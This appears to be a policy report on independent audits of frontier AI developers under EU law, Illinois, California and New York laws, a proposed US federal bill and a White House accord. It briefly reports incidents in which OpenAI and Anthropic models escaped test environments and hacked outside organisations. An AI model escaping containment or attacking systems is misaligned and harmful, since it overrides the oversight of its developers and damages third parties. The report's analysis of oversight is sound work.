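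The number of qualified people may limit the Commission more than the law does. The AI Office had more than 140 staff before enforcement began, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Fortune (2026) reported at the end of July that the EU was expanding the office.

#### External evaluation under the Code of Practice

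The AI Act does not require developers to hire outside evaluators, as CSIS points out. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models comes closer. It is a voluntary document that developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI are among those that have signed it, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

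Under the safety and security chapter, a developer promises to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate a model with systemic risk, in addition to running its own tests. The developer can skip the outside evaluation if the model is about as safe as, or safer than, one that has already been through the process, or if the developer looked for a qualified evaluator early enough and failed to find one. In the second case, it must account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

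The second exception could cover many cases while evaluators are scarce. Even where neither exception applies, the outside evaluator only tests the model. The AI Office itself monitors whether the company followed the rest of the Code.

### The first requests and the reported investigations

Accidents at OpenAI and Anthropic gave the Commission its first test. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that Claude had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. The Reuters journalist Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that the Commission was already in talks with both companies on 31 July, two days before its powers began.

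In August the Commission sent information requests to more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia, according to Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026). The Commission did not name them. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the Commission had left out some developers because it had recently been in close contact with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026).

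OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily given the AI Office documents about the hacking incidents. The office judged these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to a Euronews report described by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Virkkunen said in October that the requests covered security, external evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. The office's scientific panel held a special meeting on 9 October to discuss models that had escaped control, according to the European Commission.

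On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that these could open in December or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson said that it had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. October reports that the EU was "investigating" the companies were therefore only loosely true.

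#### Does the Act cover accidents during testing?

Some lawyers argue that the incidents fall outside the Act because they happened during tests. The Act exempts research, testing and development of a model before it goes on the market, but the exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions".

The outcome may depend on details that are not public. If a company was testing a model it had already released, the exemption is a weak defence. If the model was unreleased, the Commission could argue that a test with a route to the internet took place in the real world, and the company could answer that it had meant to keep the test in a closed environment. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could also count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

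A broad reading of the exemption would leave a large gap in oversight of internal deployment. The Commission might have to wait until a model was on sale before examining how the company had handled it.

### Which high-risk systems need an outside assessment?

In most cases, the AI Act lets providers of high-risk AI systems assess their own compliance, though press accounts sometimes suggest that it requires independent audits of all such systems. "High-risk" in the Act refers mainly to uses such as hiring, credit scoring and border control, and separate rules cover frontier models. Before a high-risk system goes on the market, its provider must complete a conformity assessment, which is a check against the Act's requirements on matters such as data, accuracy and human oversight.

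| Kind of high-risk system | Who assesses it? |
|---|---|
| Biometric systems, such as face recognition, where the provider has fully applied official EU standards or specifications | The provider or an outside body, as the provider chooses |
| Biometric systems where the provider has not fully applied them, or none exist | An outside body |
| Systems for critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, or courts and elections | The provider |
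| AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices | Whoever the rules for that product require |

The outside body is usually a "notified body", a private or public organisation that a member state has approved for this work. For biometric systems intended for the police or for immigration and asylum authorities, a government authority takes its place. Notified bodies issue certificates, which they can suspend or withdraw. The certificates last up to four years for biometric systems and up to five for products.

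A manufacturer can assess its own product, even one that contains high-risk AI, if it meets two conditions. The ordinary rules for the product must allow self-assessment, and the manufacturer must have applied official standards or specifications that cover all of the AI Act's requirements.

These duties are not yet in force. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law the EU adopted in July, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in the first three rows of the table, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for products. The Commission can extend outside assessment to the uses in the third row, taking into account how well self-assessment works and whether there are enough notified bodies.

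### China's filing and assessment system

China checks many AI services before the public can use them, and its controls on public release are much stronger than those in the US or UK. Under rules that took effect in August 2023, a provider of a generative AI service that could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and file with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. Under a 2024 technical standard for the assessment, the provider checks samples of its training data and tests the model with a large set of questions, including some that it should refuse to answer. The provider may do this itself or hire an outside firm, and officials can test the model before they accept the filing. The standard deals mainly with content, including political content, discrimination and violations of other people's rights, so a model could pass without anyone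 checking whether it might help with a cyberattack or escape its developer's control. The regulator publishes lists of the services it has accepted but not the assessments.

### Who could issue an audit finding today?

| | AISI | CAISI | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power to compel a developer | None | None | Information, access to models, restrictions and fines |
| Basis of access | Agreements with developers | Agreements with developers | Law |
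| Staff | More than 30 technical researchers in May 2024 | Two prominent departures by July 2026 | More than 140 in the AI Office, over 40 of them in AI safety |
| Early funding | £100 million for its predecessor in 2023 | $10 million for its predecessor in 2024 | Part of the Commission's budget |
| Publication | Frequent, by choice | Some results; the 2026 testing framework is confidential | No duty in the Act to publish an evaluation |

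The Commission is the only one of the three that can issue a full audit finding today without the developer's consent. It can obtain a company's safety framework and test records, compare them with the Act and decide whether the company has broken the law. It can also go beyond checking compliance and ask a developer for better safeguards if an evaluation reveals a serious systemic risk. By 6 December it had not announced any such finding.

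AISI now publishes mostly evaluations of models. It also has the technical skill to contribute to an audit, and a developer could invite it to check whether the company had kept its own promises. CAISI could do the same in principle, but a finding under the June framework would do little to convince outsiders while the framework's criteria remain secret.

Because its safety unit is small, the Commission will probably need outside experts for much of the technical work. The most experienced candidates include METR and Apollo, which already have agreements with the companies the Commission may investigate. Its conflict-of-interest rules would require it to take those agreements into account.

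## What audits do US state laws require?

Illinois appears to be the only US state that requires frontier developers to have an independent audit, and its requirement starts in 2028. California and New York make large developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but let them decide whether outsiders check their work. The law firm summary *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) describes the three laws as sharing one template. The audit is Illinois's most important addition to that template.

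### Who needs an audit in Illinois, and when?

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. Its audit duty applies to a "large frontier developer", meaning a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations and that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. California's law uses the same thresholds.

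The Act does not name any companies. From 1 January 2027, large frontier developers must file a yearly statement with the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, which will publish a list of those that have filed. Because of the revenue condition, a laboratory that trained a very dangerous model for its own research and sold almost nothing would not need an audit.

The Act takes effect in January 2027, but the duties to follow a framework and hire an auditor start on 1 January 2028. A company that qualifies later has 90 days before its audit duty begins. *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, a report by the local radio station Rewind 93.5, says lawmakers had originally planned to start in 2027. Other late amendments covered the auditor's qualifications, the audit's content and the protection of company secrets. They responded to concerns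 from Anthropic, the advocacy group Secure AI, Republican senators and the emergency agency.

The Act sets no deadline for the first report. An auditor who started on the first day would have no record of compliance with the Illinois rules to examine, so the first informative reports may not appear until late 2028 or 2029. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers use the delay to run a trial audit.

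### What does the auditor check?

The auditor checks compliance with Section 10 of the Act, which requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer sets capability thresholds, protects model weights, uses third parties to assess risks and manages the risks of internal deployment. The developer must also publish a report with each new model, and it may not mislead the public about catastrophic risk.

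This is a compliance audit. The auditor compares the company's conduct with its own promises and with the list of subjects it had to cover. Section 10 does not require an adequacy assessment.

The Act's text requires a narrower audit than the one Levi and colleagues describe, which covers compliance with the whole Act. Read literally, it doesn't require the auditor to check compliance with the duty to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours (Section 15) or with the whistleblower protections (Section 20). An auditor could still examine how the company handles incidents, since that is one of the framework's ten subjects. The omission of incident reporting is odd because the Act lets developers comply with an equivalent federal law instead only if that law requires audits that cover incident reporting.

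The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether it has given senior staff the authority to carry out the framework. This may be the most useful part of the audit, because an auditor who has to assess the safety team's authority has good reason to find out whether managers can overrule it.

### Independence and access

The developer chooses and pays its auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The Act does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether Accenture, a major customer of Anthropic, could audit it. The Act also does not stop an auditor from selling the developer other services, limit how many years the same firm can serve, or make the auditor's staff wait before they take a job with the developer.

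An auditor must be competent and have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could qualify by bringing in specialists. Illinois does not license auditors, so the developer is the first to judge whether a firm qualifies. The audit must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which are well developed for company accounts but not for frontier AI.

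The rules on access are stronger. The auditor has a right to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of the documents the company publishes under the Act. An Illinois developer can require the auditor to read documents on its premises and can restrict notes and copies, but it cannot use these security rules to withhold necessary material.

However, the Act refers only to "materials", not to staff interviews or model tests, and it has no procedure for settling disputes over what is necessary. An auditor could disclose a refusal in the report, which must describe the methods used and the kind of information reviewed.

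### What goes into the report, and who sees it?

The lead auditor signs the report, which must contain:

- a judgement of whether the company has "substantially complied"
- any material deviations, the reasons for them and recommendations for improvement
- the assessment of internal controls
- the names of the people involved, and any conflicts of interest
- the methods and the nature of the evidence

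The auditor delivers this report to the developer. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the emergency agency and the state's attorney general. It may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. As far as those concerns allow, it must say what kind of information it removed and why.

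State officials have no clear right to see the whole report. They can request access, but the same redactions apply. Another clause of the Act exempts unredacted audit reports in the state's possession from freedom of information requests, so lawmakers seem to have expected officials to obtain some. The Act also doesn't give the auditor its own right to publish. METR could tell readers that Anthropic's redactions had weakened its public case, but an Illinois auditor may have to negotiate for that freedom in its contract.

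The Illinois Act caps penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and only the attorney general can sue. A developer can face a penalty if it doesn't have the audit, doesn't publish a required document, makes a misleading statement or breaks its own framework. The Act sets no penalty for an auditor who does careless work. A $3 million penalty is 0.6% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year, and it is trivial for the largest developers. The European Commission can impose far larger fines.

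### Can a company pass with a weak framework?

The hypothetical developer described earlier kept its promise to test whether every new model could help with biological weapons, but it tested only the finished product. An Illinois auditor could find that this company had substantially complied. The Act would require the company to write something about internal deployment, which its framework had ignored, but would not require it to promise anything demanding. A company could describe its approach to all ten subjects and still set its danger thresholds so high that no model would ever reach them.

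Supporters of compliance audits can reply that a published promise becomes enforceable. If a developer violates its framework, the attorney general can seek a penalty, and the audit provides a way to discover the violation. A developer may weaken a promise, but it has to publish any material change and a justification within 30 days. Journalists, lawmakers and rival companies can then compare the new version with the old one and with other companies' frameworks.

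Comparing companies' audits is only useful to people who also read the frameworks. Two companies could receive equally clean reports even if one promised to stop a release at a stated level of danger and the other promised only to "consider appropriate measures". The penalties also give companies a reason to be vague, because an auditor could easily show that the first company broke its promise, but not the second. Penalties this small may not change companies' behavior much, but the embarrassment of a published failure could.

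I think the reply justifies the audits, but it doesn't justify treating a clean report as evidence that a company is safe. The audits should reveal the most about companies that already make specific promises. They will reveal less about a company with a vague framework, unless the auditor points out the vagueness in the recommendations section.

### California's disclosure law

California came close to requiring audits twice. SB 1047 would have made them mandatory, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, according to Lawfare. An earlier version of its successor, SB 53, also included third-party audits, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California Pushes AI Regulation as Experts Reveal Looming Dangers*. The version that passed in 2025 left them out, the law firm ZwillGen noted.

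Under SB 53, developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk before they release a model and describe the role of any third-party evaluators, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, compared with 72 hours in Illinois and New York.

The lack of an audit makes the law hard to enforce. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argued that the state would have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions to find out whether a company had kept its commitments. The group was campaigning for stronger federal rules, but this criticism seems correct, because outsiders would see little sign that a company had skipped a promised test.

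*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace on 10 November, gives a more favourable account of SB 53. It describes the law as a way to gather evidence while the science is still uncertain. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies check the claims. The report recommends that California strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem", meaning the people and institutions that can do this checking. It also recommends that the state get enough information about serious incidents and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

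The two accounts conflict less than they first appear to. SB 53 gives officials documents and incident reports to check, but it doesn't require an independent examiner to verify the documents inside the company. Singer and colleagues call the law a "critical first step" and want more to follow. Some of the report's contributors have since joined companies or agencies with a stake in the subject, including Anthropic, OpenAI and the California office that receives the incident reports, and one works at Transluce.

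#### Rules for auditors without a duty to be audited

On 9 September 2026, Newsom signed two more laws, SB 813 and AB 1405. Unlike Illinois's law, they do not seem to require developers to hire an auditor, though the CBS News headline *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* could suggest otherwise. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) describes a framework for the organisations that assess AI and a public registry of auditors, but does not mention such a requirement.

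SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs), state-approved private bodies that would assess AI systems. AB 1405 tells a state agency to set up a registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). From that date, only registered auditors may carry out a "covered AI audit", an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. An assessment of a developer's compliance with SB 53 would probably count.

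OpenAI supported both laws. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because it feared that California would create its own auditing standards while national and international ones were still in development. Separate standards could be a nuisance for a firm that audits the same developer for several states. But the registry would also give California a list of auditors that the state can control, which Illinois lacks. If California later requires audits, it will already have rules about who can do them.

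### New York's law and the verifier bills

Early drafts of New York's frontier AI law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, required a yearly independent audit, but negotiators dropped it. Legislators rewrote the act in 2026 along the lines of California's law, and the current version requires no audit. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes Illinois's audit requirement as having "no analog in California or New York law".

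Two identical bills would restore the missing check by requiring each large frontier developer to hire a "third party verifier" every year. S10373 was introduced in the New York State Senate (2026) on 15 May, and A11636 was introduced in the New York State Assembly (2026) on 29 July. The penalties would match those in Illinois, but the bills differ from the Illinois law in several ways.

| | Illinois law | New York bills |
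|---|---|---|
| Subject of the check | Compliance with the rules on frameworks, and internal controls | Compliance with the framework, its clarity, the company's redactions and its statements about risk |
| Who may do it | A competent firm with no financial interest in the developer | A firm with no financial stake; from 2029, only firms the state has accredited |
| Public information | Summary and redacted report, from the developer within 30 days | Summary only, from the verifier within 60 days |
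| State access | Redacted report | Unredacted report on request |

The New York bills address secrecy better. The verifier would judge whether the developer's redactions were lawful, so the developer would no longer decide alone what readers may see. It would also report whether the developer's statements about catastrophic risk were inconsistent with its own findings. METR did something similar with Anthropic's August risk report, but only by agreement with the company.

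The public would see less of the report, since the bills exempt the full text from New York's freedom of information law. But the verifier would write the summary, which would make it harder for a developer to present a bad result as a good one. The bills omit the Illinois requirement for a detailed assessment of internal controls. A company with a weak framework could still pass, although the verifier would have to identify where the framework was too vague to check.

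The bills would also let the state decide who can be a verifier. By 1 July 2028, the office that oversees the RAISE Act would have to write rules for accrediting and dismissing verifiers, and for how much access developers must give them. It could bar a verifier's employees from working for a frontier developer for a period after they leave. From 1 January 2029, developers could use only accredited firms. That leaves six months after the rules are due to accredit enough firms. Unlike the EU's Code of Practice, the bills make no exception for a developer that cannot find a qualified verifier.

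Neither bill appears to have moved beyond committee. The Senate version went to the Committee on Internet and Technology, and the Assembly version to the Committee on Science and Technology. New York's two-year legislative session runs through the end of 2026, so unless lawmakers pass the bills in its last weeks, supporters will have to introduce them again in January 2027.

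## What would US federal law and the White House accord add?

Illinois auditors will check whether AI developers keep their own promises. A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would add a check on whether the largest developers' promises are good enough and let the government halt a dangerous model. Under a White House accord, six companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. The accord has no legal force and leaves nearly every detail of the audits to the companies.

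### Who would the FRONTIER Act cover?

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill (H.R. 9925) in July 2026. The text from the U.S. House of Representatives has three tiers of developer, and each tier keeps the duties of the one below it:

- A frontier developer has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. It must publish a report with each new model and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
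- A large frontier developer has also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. It must publish and follow a safety framework, and hire an auditor every year to check that it does.
- A very large frontier developer has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion over the same period. It must also retain a federally licensed independent verification organization (IVO) to assess whether its safety framework and practices are adequate.

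Revenue and spending include those of affiliates. Illinois also counts affiliates, but its threshold is based only on revenue, which must exceed $500 million in the previous calendar year.

Suppose three invented developers have each trained a model above the threshold. The revenue and spending in this table are totals for the past 36 months.

| Developer | Revenue | Development spending | Under the FRONTIER Act | Under Illinois law |
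|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $300 million | $1.2 billion | Yearly compliance audit | No audit |
| B | $600 million | $1.5 billion | Yearly compliance audit | Yearly compliance audit, but only if more than $500 million of the revenue came in the last calendar year |
| C | $8 billion | $12 billion | Yearly compliance audit and continuing IVO assessment | Yearly compliance audit, unless revenue collapsed in the last calendar year |

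Whether Illinois would require Developer B to have an audit depends on when it earned the $600 million. It would not need one if its revenue was $200 million in each of the three years, but it would if its revenue rose from $20 million to $60 million and then $520 million. If the $600 million was its revenue for the last calendar year alone, Illinois would clearly require an audit.

The bill would cover some smaller companies that Illinois's act doesn't, such as Developer A, but would miss some that the act covers. A company that earned $600 million last year and spent $800 million on development over three years would need an audit only under Illinois's act. Few companies would face both laws, because the bill would probably preempt the state one. The *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, includes Illinois's act among the laws the bill's preemption clause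 targets.

Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation who supports the bill, points out a gap in the top tier. A company must pass both thresholds to count as very large, so one that spent well over $10 billion before earning anything would not qualify. If it earned less than $50 million, it would not even need a compliance audit. King would apply the top tier to a company that passes either threshold. He also objects that officials could raise the limit of 10^26 operations but never lower it, although more efficient training may produce equally dangerous models with fewer operations.

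### The yearly compliance audit

The compliance audit in the federal bill shares much of its wording with the one in Illinois, including the rules on who chooses and pays the auditor, what goes into the report and when the developer must publish it. But the federal bill would give auditors a right to "personnel" and "systems" as well as the "materials" covered in Illinois. An auditor could therefore interview the safety team about a launch decision or examine the software that monitors a model, if this was reasonably necessary for the audit.

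The bill would also partly address the problem of weak frameworks. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for every large developer's framework. A company whose framework promised almost nothing could then be breaking federal law. The auditor might not report this, though, because the audit covers compliance with the framework rather than with the minimum requirements, so the Under Secretary's staff would have to read the frameworks themselves.

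The bill leaves unclear whether officials would see the whole audit report. One clause gives the Under Secretary and the US attorney general access to a redacted version, but another requires a developer that redacts a publication to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy. Congress would need to settle this before passing the bill.

Federal penalties would be much larger than those in Illinois, where the maximum is $3 million for a repeated violation. Under the federal law, a developer could owe up to $1 million for each day of a violation, or up to $365 million for a full year without an auditor. State attorneys general who opted in to receive reports could also sue.

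### The continuing adequacy assessment

The IVO assessment is the bill's largest addition to existing law. It would cover a very large developer's framework, management, monitoring and safeguards, including those for models it uses only internally. The IVO would decide how often to report, but at least every six months. Each report would start a short exchange:

1. The IVO sends its report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time.
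2. Within 14 days, the developer tells the IVO what it has done, or will do, about any recommended fixes.
3. Within seven more days, the IVO gives a signed opinion on whether that is enough.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy. It also sends the Under Secretary an account of the findings, including the IVO's opinion.

An IVO that changed its conclusion, for example after learning that a new model could get around a company's safeguards it had approved, would have seven days to report the change. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time, such as after a serious incident.

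These rules would give the IVO more independence from the developer than METR or Apollo has today. The developer could impose security rules but not refuse necessary access, and the IVO would have to report any material limits on its work. If federal or state officials thought a redaction went too far, the Under Secretary could read the full report and decide whether the law allowed the redaction.

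#### Do the benefits outweigh the risk?

To pass the IVO's assessment, a developer must reduce a model's catastrophic risk enough that its anticipated benefits outweigh the risk. Suppose an assessor expects a model to save 10,000 lives a year by speeding up medical research. The assessor also thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that the model will help someone start a pandemic that kills 5 million people. The expected loss is 5,000 lives a year, so the model passes. If the chance were 1 in 400, the expected loss would be 12,500 lives a year and the model would fail.

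All these numbers are invented, and a real assessor would also have to guess most of them. No test could probably distinguish a risk of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 400 when the event has never happened. The estimate of benefits would be just as open to dispute, and the developer would have a strong incentive to make it large.

The test also compares total benefits with total risk. In the first case, a cheap filter might halve the chance of a pandemic, but the developer could pass without it because the benefits already outweigh the risk. A better test would also cover whether the developer had taken every reasonable precaution. The Under Secretary could perhaps add this when setting minimum requirements for assessments, but the bill does not require it.

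### How would an organisation get a licence?

An applicant for a licence would give the Under Secretary a plan describing its methods, its staff's technical qualifications, any subcontractors, how it would prescribe fixes, and how it would keep up with new technology. To grant the licence, the Under Secretary would have to find that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and that every part of its plan was adequate to ensure that the models the applicant assessed met the benefit-risk test. Panels of experts on particular risks could advise on these decisions.

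The second requirement may be too demanding. There is no agreed way to apply the benefit-risk test, so an honest official might struggle to find that any plan would *ensure* the right result. But an official who read "ensure" loosely could license almost anyone with a sensible plan.

The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence of an IVO that misled officials, lost its independence or relied on obsolete methods. An IVO would also lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to fail the test, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer did not make. That exception would give IVOs a good reason to put their doubts in writing.

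If a model assessed by a licensed IVO caused a catastrophe, victims could sue the IVO only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. This protection might encourage qualified groups to apply for licences, since lawsuits over a single disaster could otherwise bankrupt them. But the threat of losing its licence would then be almost the only legal pressure on an IVO to do careful work.

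### What follows a bad assessment?

Failing the benefit-risk test would not automatically stop a model. The bill sets penalties of up to $1 million a day if a very large developer has no IVO, refuses it access or does not respond to its report, but none for failing the test or rejecting a recommended fix. The Under Secretary would have to write rules on when a fix becomes compulsory, so the assessment's force would depend largely on that official.

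The bill has a faster procedure for "imminent catastrophic risk". An IVO that found such a risk would have to refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. With or without a referral, the Secretary could suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. The order could apply to any frontier developer, including one too small to need an IVO.

The first order would be provisional and last at most 45 days. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, unless the danger was too imminent. It could also request a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. A final order would require written findings and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with new findings. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

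These powers are broader than the word "imminent" suggests. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material *risk* of disaster. Read literally, these definitions would let the Secretary act whenever a model posed such a risk today, even if the disaster might be years away. Courts could hear only constitutional challenges to a provisional order until a final one replaced it, so a developer might have to shelve a model for weeks before a judge could hear its other objections.

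The bill would also make an emergency order the only lawful way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. If it passed, the administration could no longer use export controls on these grounds, as it did with two of Anthropic's models in June 2026.

### A new office without a budget

The bill grew out of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages that Obernolte and Trahan released in June. The draft would have required every large frontier developer with more than $500 million in revenue to have a licensed IVO check both compliance and adequacy, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Developer A would have needed neither check under the draft. Developer B might have needed an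 adequacy assessment under the draft, but it would need only a compliance audit under the July bill.

The draft also put CAISI in charge of licensing and gave it $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, special pay powers and the right to charge fees to IVOs and large developers. A separate section, which the July bill lacks, protected employees who reported violations of federal AI law. Those employees could help auditors, who may not know which records to ask for.

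Critics of the July bill object that it creates a very powerful office with almost no resources. Within 180 days of enactment, the Under Secretary would have to write rules on frameworks, the licensing of IVOs, and which changes to a model or framework require new disclosures. The Under Secretary would then license the IVOs and review incident reports. Yet the bill authorises no money for the office and gives it no special hiring powers. Its only fees would pay for a register of developers. The Secretary of Commerce would choose the Under Secretary, and the bill does not mention Senate confirmation.

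Congress could still fund the office through its yearly spending bills, but the deadlines make the omission more serious. Very large developers would have a year to retain an IVO from the day the Under Secretary first licensed one that could take on the work, and the bill sets no deadline for that first licence. If the office had too few experts to judge the applications, adequacy assessments might not start for years, and no developer would be breaking the law.

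#### The case for flexible licensing

Supporters reply that Congress should not write the technical rules itself. King argues that any standards in the law would soon become outdated, and that even the model may one day be the wrong thing to regulate, because so much depends on how customers adapt it. Under the bill, each IVO would propose its own methods and update them as models changed. King also expects IVOs to compete for business on the quality of their work. The idea resembles the "regulatory markets" that the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark proposed in 2023, in which the government sets the goals and licensed private regulators compete to meet them.

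The argument for flexibility is persuasive, because a law written in 2023 might have required tests that today's models pass easily or can distinguish from real use. The bill also won over some critics of the June draft. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI had called the draft "net-negative as written", but described the new bill as "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", according to King.

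However, flexible rules need a more capable regulator than fixed ones. Officials who license IVOs have to judge whether the IVOs' methods would detect a dangerous model, which is harder than checking whether a company ran a required test. King wants Congress to invest heavily in CAISI so that it can supply shared methods, which would help. As written, the bill gives the Under Secretary the job of licensing IVOs but drops the funding that the June draft provided.

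### The White House accord

The bill went to two House committees, and President Trump opposes federal legislation on AI safety. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the accord as a stopgap. Trump signed the two-page document on 29 September 2026 with leaders of six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX). Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

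Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four steps for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave, both in training and in use. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and should stop models from hacking into systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
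3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor, and makes sure that the company fixes the problems they find.

This structure is sensible, and the fourth step would make it harder for a manager who can overrule the safety team to suppress a warning, because the warning would also go to the board. But some of the companies were already doing parts of this or had promised to (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord may matter most at companies that have given few outsiders access, such as SpaceX, which did not take part in METR's pilot early in the year.

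The accord set no dates. The White House created a task force to oversee AI policy, and the task force adopted its charter in October (Gold 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). On 3 December it met the six companies and they agreed on a timetable (listed in Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

| By the end of | What each company agreed to do |
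|---|---|
| December 2026 | Hire an outside auditor, set up its own safety-monitoring team, and announce how and when it will introduce technical controls |
| January 2027 | Adopt basic internal standards for those controls and try to have independent directors meet to check whether it is keeping to the accord |

### What does the accord leave open?

The accord does not define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, as Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO*. A company could therefore hire a firm that had helped design the controls under review, and two companies could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. Desai is right about these omissions, though she runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited assessments of AI, and would benefit from stricter rules about who can do them.

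The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report on the December meeting, names no auditor for any of the six companies. Some companies may try to count outsiders they already work with as their auditor. Before the meeting, Accenture and METR were working at Anthropic, and OpenAI had agreements with four assessors. The accord's phrase "auditor or evaluator" seems broad enough to include them. But Transluce's six-week study of OpenAI's alignment tests, for example, would not show whether the company's controls against biological threats work.

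The subject of the audits is also vague. Under the accord, an outside auditor assesses whether a company's controls work. The White House's December statement says the auditor will "monitor model safety", which could mean testing models rather than checking the company. The timetable makes this harder to resolve, because companies must hire their auditors a month before they must have minimum standards for the controls. An auditor may sign a contract without knowing the criteria, which the company under review will write.

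Stan notes that the companies have not agreed on when the auditors must finish. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract and receive its first report years later. A single audit might also be enough, since the published commitments do not call for yearly audits like those in Illinois.

They also include no promise to publish any of the auditor's findings. The auditor reports to a committee of the company's board, which may help the directors but gives outsiders no way to know whether the auditor found serious problems. The companies could fix this without a new law by publishing a summary of the findings, the scope of the work and any limits on the auditor's access, as METR already does for its assessments.

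The accord gives the government no penalty to impose on a company that breaks its promises. Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that he was sceptical of putting so much faith in it, given the companies' recent hacking incidents. Public embarrassment could still have some effect on a company that missed the deadline for hiring an auditor, because anyone could see the failure, but it would have much less effect on a company that hired one and ignored the findings.

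## What did earlier compulsory audits of algorithms achieve?

Two laws already require companies to hire outside auditors for their algorithms every year. The New York City law covers software that screens job applicants, and the EU law covers the largest online platforms. Both have led to public reports on matters that companies used to keep private. But the reports rarely show whether an algorithm is fair or safe, and regulators have made little visible use of them.

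### Bias audits in New York City

New York City passed Local Law 144 in 2021 and began to enforce it on 5 July 2023. An employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year, and must post a summary of the results online and notify applicants about the tool. Penalties range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

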